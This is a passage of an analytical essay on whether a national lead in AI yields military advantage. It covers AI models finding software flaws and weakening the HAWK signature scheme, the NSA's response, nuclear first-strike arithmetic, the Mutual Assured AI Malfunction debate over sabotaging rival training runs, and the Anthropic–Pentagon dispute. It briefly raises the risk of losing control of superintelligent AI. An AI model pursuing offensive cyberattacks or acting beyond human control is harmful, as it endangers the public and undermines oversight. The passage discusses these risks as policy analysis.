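The improvement in the second skill, finding flaws, is less certain. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people may have found more because they were searching much harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

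Being seven months ahead of trend would be a useful military lead, but software flaws stop working as weapons once they are repaired. Two RAND researchers, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied a collection of secret flaws in 2017 and found that they stayed usable for nearly seven years on average. People did the searching then, and outsiders rediscovered only about 6 per cent of the flaws each year. If American and Chinese models now search the same programs, each side will probably find the other's secret flaws much sooner, and defenders will repair more of them.

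Rivals also catch up quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own about four months after Anthropic's announcement. The weaker Kimi K3 once completed a simulated network attack, though UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulation had no active defenders.

Cyberattacks have also affected the outcome of wars less than many people expected. About an hour before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces used. Ukraine switched to other systems, including Starlink, and kept fighting. Better AI could make such attacks more frequent and their damage harder to repair, but an attacker would still have to take advantage of the disruption before the defender recovered.

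### Code-breaking

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used its Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or published a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

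The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

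Any country's intelligence agency could afford $100,000, but it might not have access to a frontier model. That access could therefore matter more here than the size of a military budget.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal agencies warned that AI companies had found problems with some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The new quantum-resistant standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to their findings.

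The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. One fear was that China would steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing these accounts of a request.

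A secret way to read an enemy's messages could be one of the most valuable results of a lead in AI. But it works only while the enemy keeps using the weak encryption, and Beijing received the government's warning at the same time as everyone else. How quickly each side replaces its encryption may therefore matter more than who finds a weakness first.

Suppose the United States replaces its vulnerable systems in one year and China takes three, and China discovers the same weakness after six months. Each side can read some of the other's traffic for the next six months. After that, the United States can read China's for two more years, while China can no longer read new American messages. If the replacement times were reversed, China would have the longer advantage despite finding the weakness second.

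### Could a lead become a decisive advantage?

Some people think a large enough lead in AI would let one country overpower all the others. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells training data.

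They describe two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country defeat its rivals in anything short of nuclear war, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their power and water systems. A "strategic monopoly" would also make rivals' nuclear weapons useless. AI might find submarines underwater, locate every mobile missile launcher, or make missile defence work. They think the most likely route is AI that automates its own research and leaves rivals too far behind to catch up.

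Some RAND researchers take seriously the possibility that a lead in AI would bring military power. One of them, Jim Mitre, told a Senate committee in 2025 that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a first cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation (The Washington Times, 2025). An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more sceptical of such weapons, arguing that genius has fewer chances to win decisive victories than people might expect. It also discusses the limits of speed on the battlefield.

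Nuclear forces are the hardest test of the claim, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance q of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is q¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
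| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each enemy nuclear launcher would probably face retaliation. Submarines make the task harder, since one that survives can carry dozens of warheads. The chances of destroying each launcher are also not independent, because a decoy that fools the attacker's software once might fool it many times. The attacker could not safely rehearse the whole operation.

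AI could still make nuclear war more likely without making a first strike safe. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes a RAND paper in which the main danger is that AI could encourage people to take terrible risks. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), a country that fears for its missiles may build more of them or consider using them first. Its decision depends on what its leaders believe the other side can do.

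A lead in AI may also be too short to turn into new weapons. By the best measurements, China is about half a year behind the US, while a new class of submarine or a missile defence system takes a decade or more to design and build. To detect submarines, for example, a country would need sensors across the ocean as well as software to interpret their data. A rival could have a similar model long before the weapons were ready. Cyberweapons are an exception because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Automated AI research could lengthen the lead.

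The United States had a far clearer lead from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war. A government may be unable or unwilling to use an advantage that looks decisive.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend a dash for monopoly. They predict that it would fail, for reasons modelled on nuclear deterrence:

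1. If one country built superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether that country controlled it or lost control of it.
2. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project. They could start with spying and hidden sabotage of training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to missiles.
3. The leader could not protect itself well. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in.
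4. Knowing this, no country would make an open bid for dominance.

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. The argument is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's talk of a battle for knowledge supremacy, since it implies that rivals would attack a country that came close to winning.

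Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed MAIM for RAND as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government would have to attack first, because of what it thinks a rival's software may soon be able to do.

MAIM depends on governments detecting each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than MAIM assumes. A breakthrough in methods might not change how a data centre looks from above, so a government could miss a real danger or attack a harmless project.

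Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the whole scheme, partly because leads in AI are short. If a country is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months only brings the two sides level, so the rival might have to attack repeatedly. Short leads also make sabotage less necessary, since a country that expects to catch up in six months has little reason to risk war with a nuclear power.

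Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They expect governments to be tempted to use sabotage in any case, and think the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good argument for preparing for sabotage, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection.

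Others would rather reduce the incentive to race or attack. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose by raising the risks of war and of losing control of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

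In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous for the United States. They want Washington to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI, so that the country could survive whether or not it reached AGI first. A practical advantage of this strategy is that it doesn't require anyone to know who is ahead or by how much. Participants in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's lead in AGI would last, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

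### Is a company's lead the state's?

Private companies own the best American models, although the United States appears as a single competitor in all these arguments. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much private ownership can matter. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and in early 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

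The courts have disagreed about the designation, which rests on two laws. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

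The dispute may leave the American armed forces with a smaller lead than American industry has. Anthropic's competitors are close to it in capability, which limits the loss, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break. But replacing a model is slow once people have built their work around it. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude during strikes on Iran just after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it.

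The government can more easily stop a company than get it to cooperate willingly. In June the government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, and VandeHei reports that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. But it learned of the weaknesses in cryptography because Anthropic and OpenAI told it. A company that expected punishment for its views might share less.

China's government has stronger legal powers, including a 2017 law that obliges organisations to assist with intelligence work. But its companies publish many of their best models, so other armed forces can use them too. Likewise, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, for military intelligence work.
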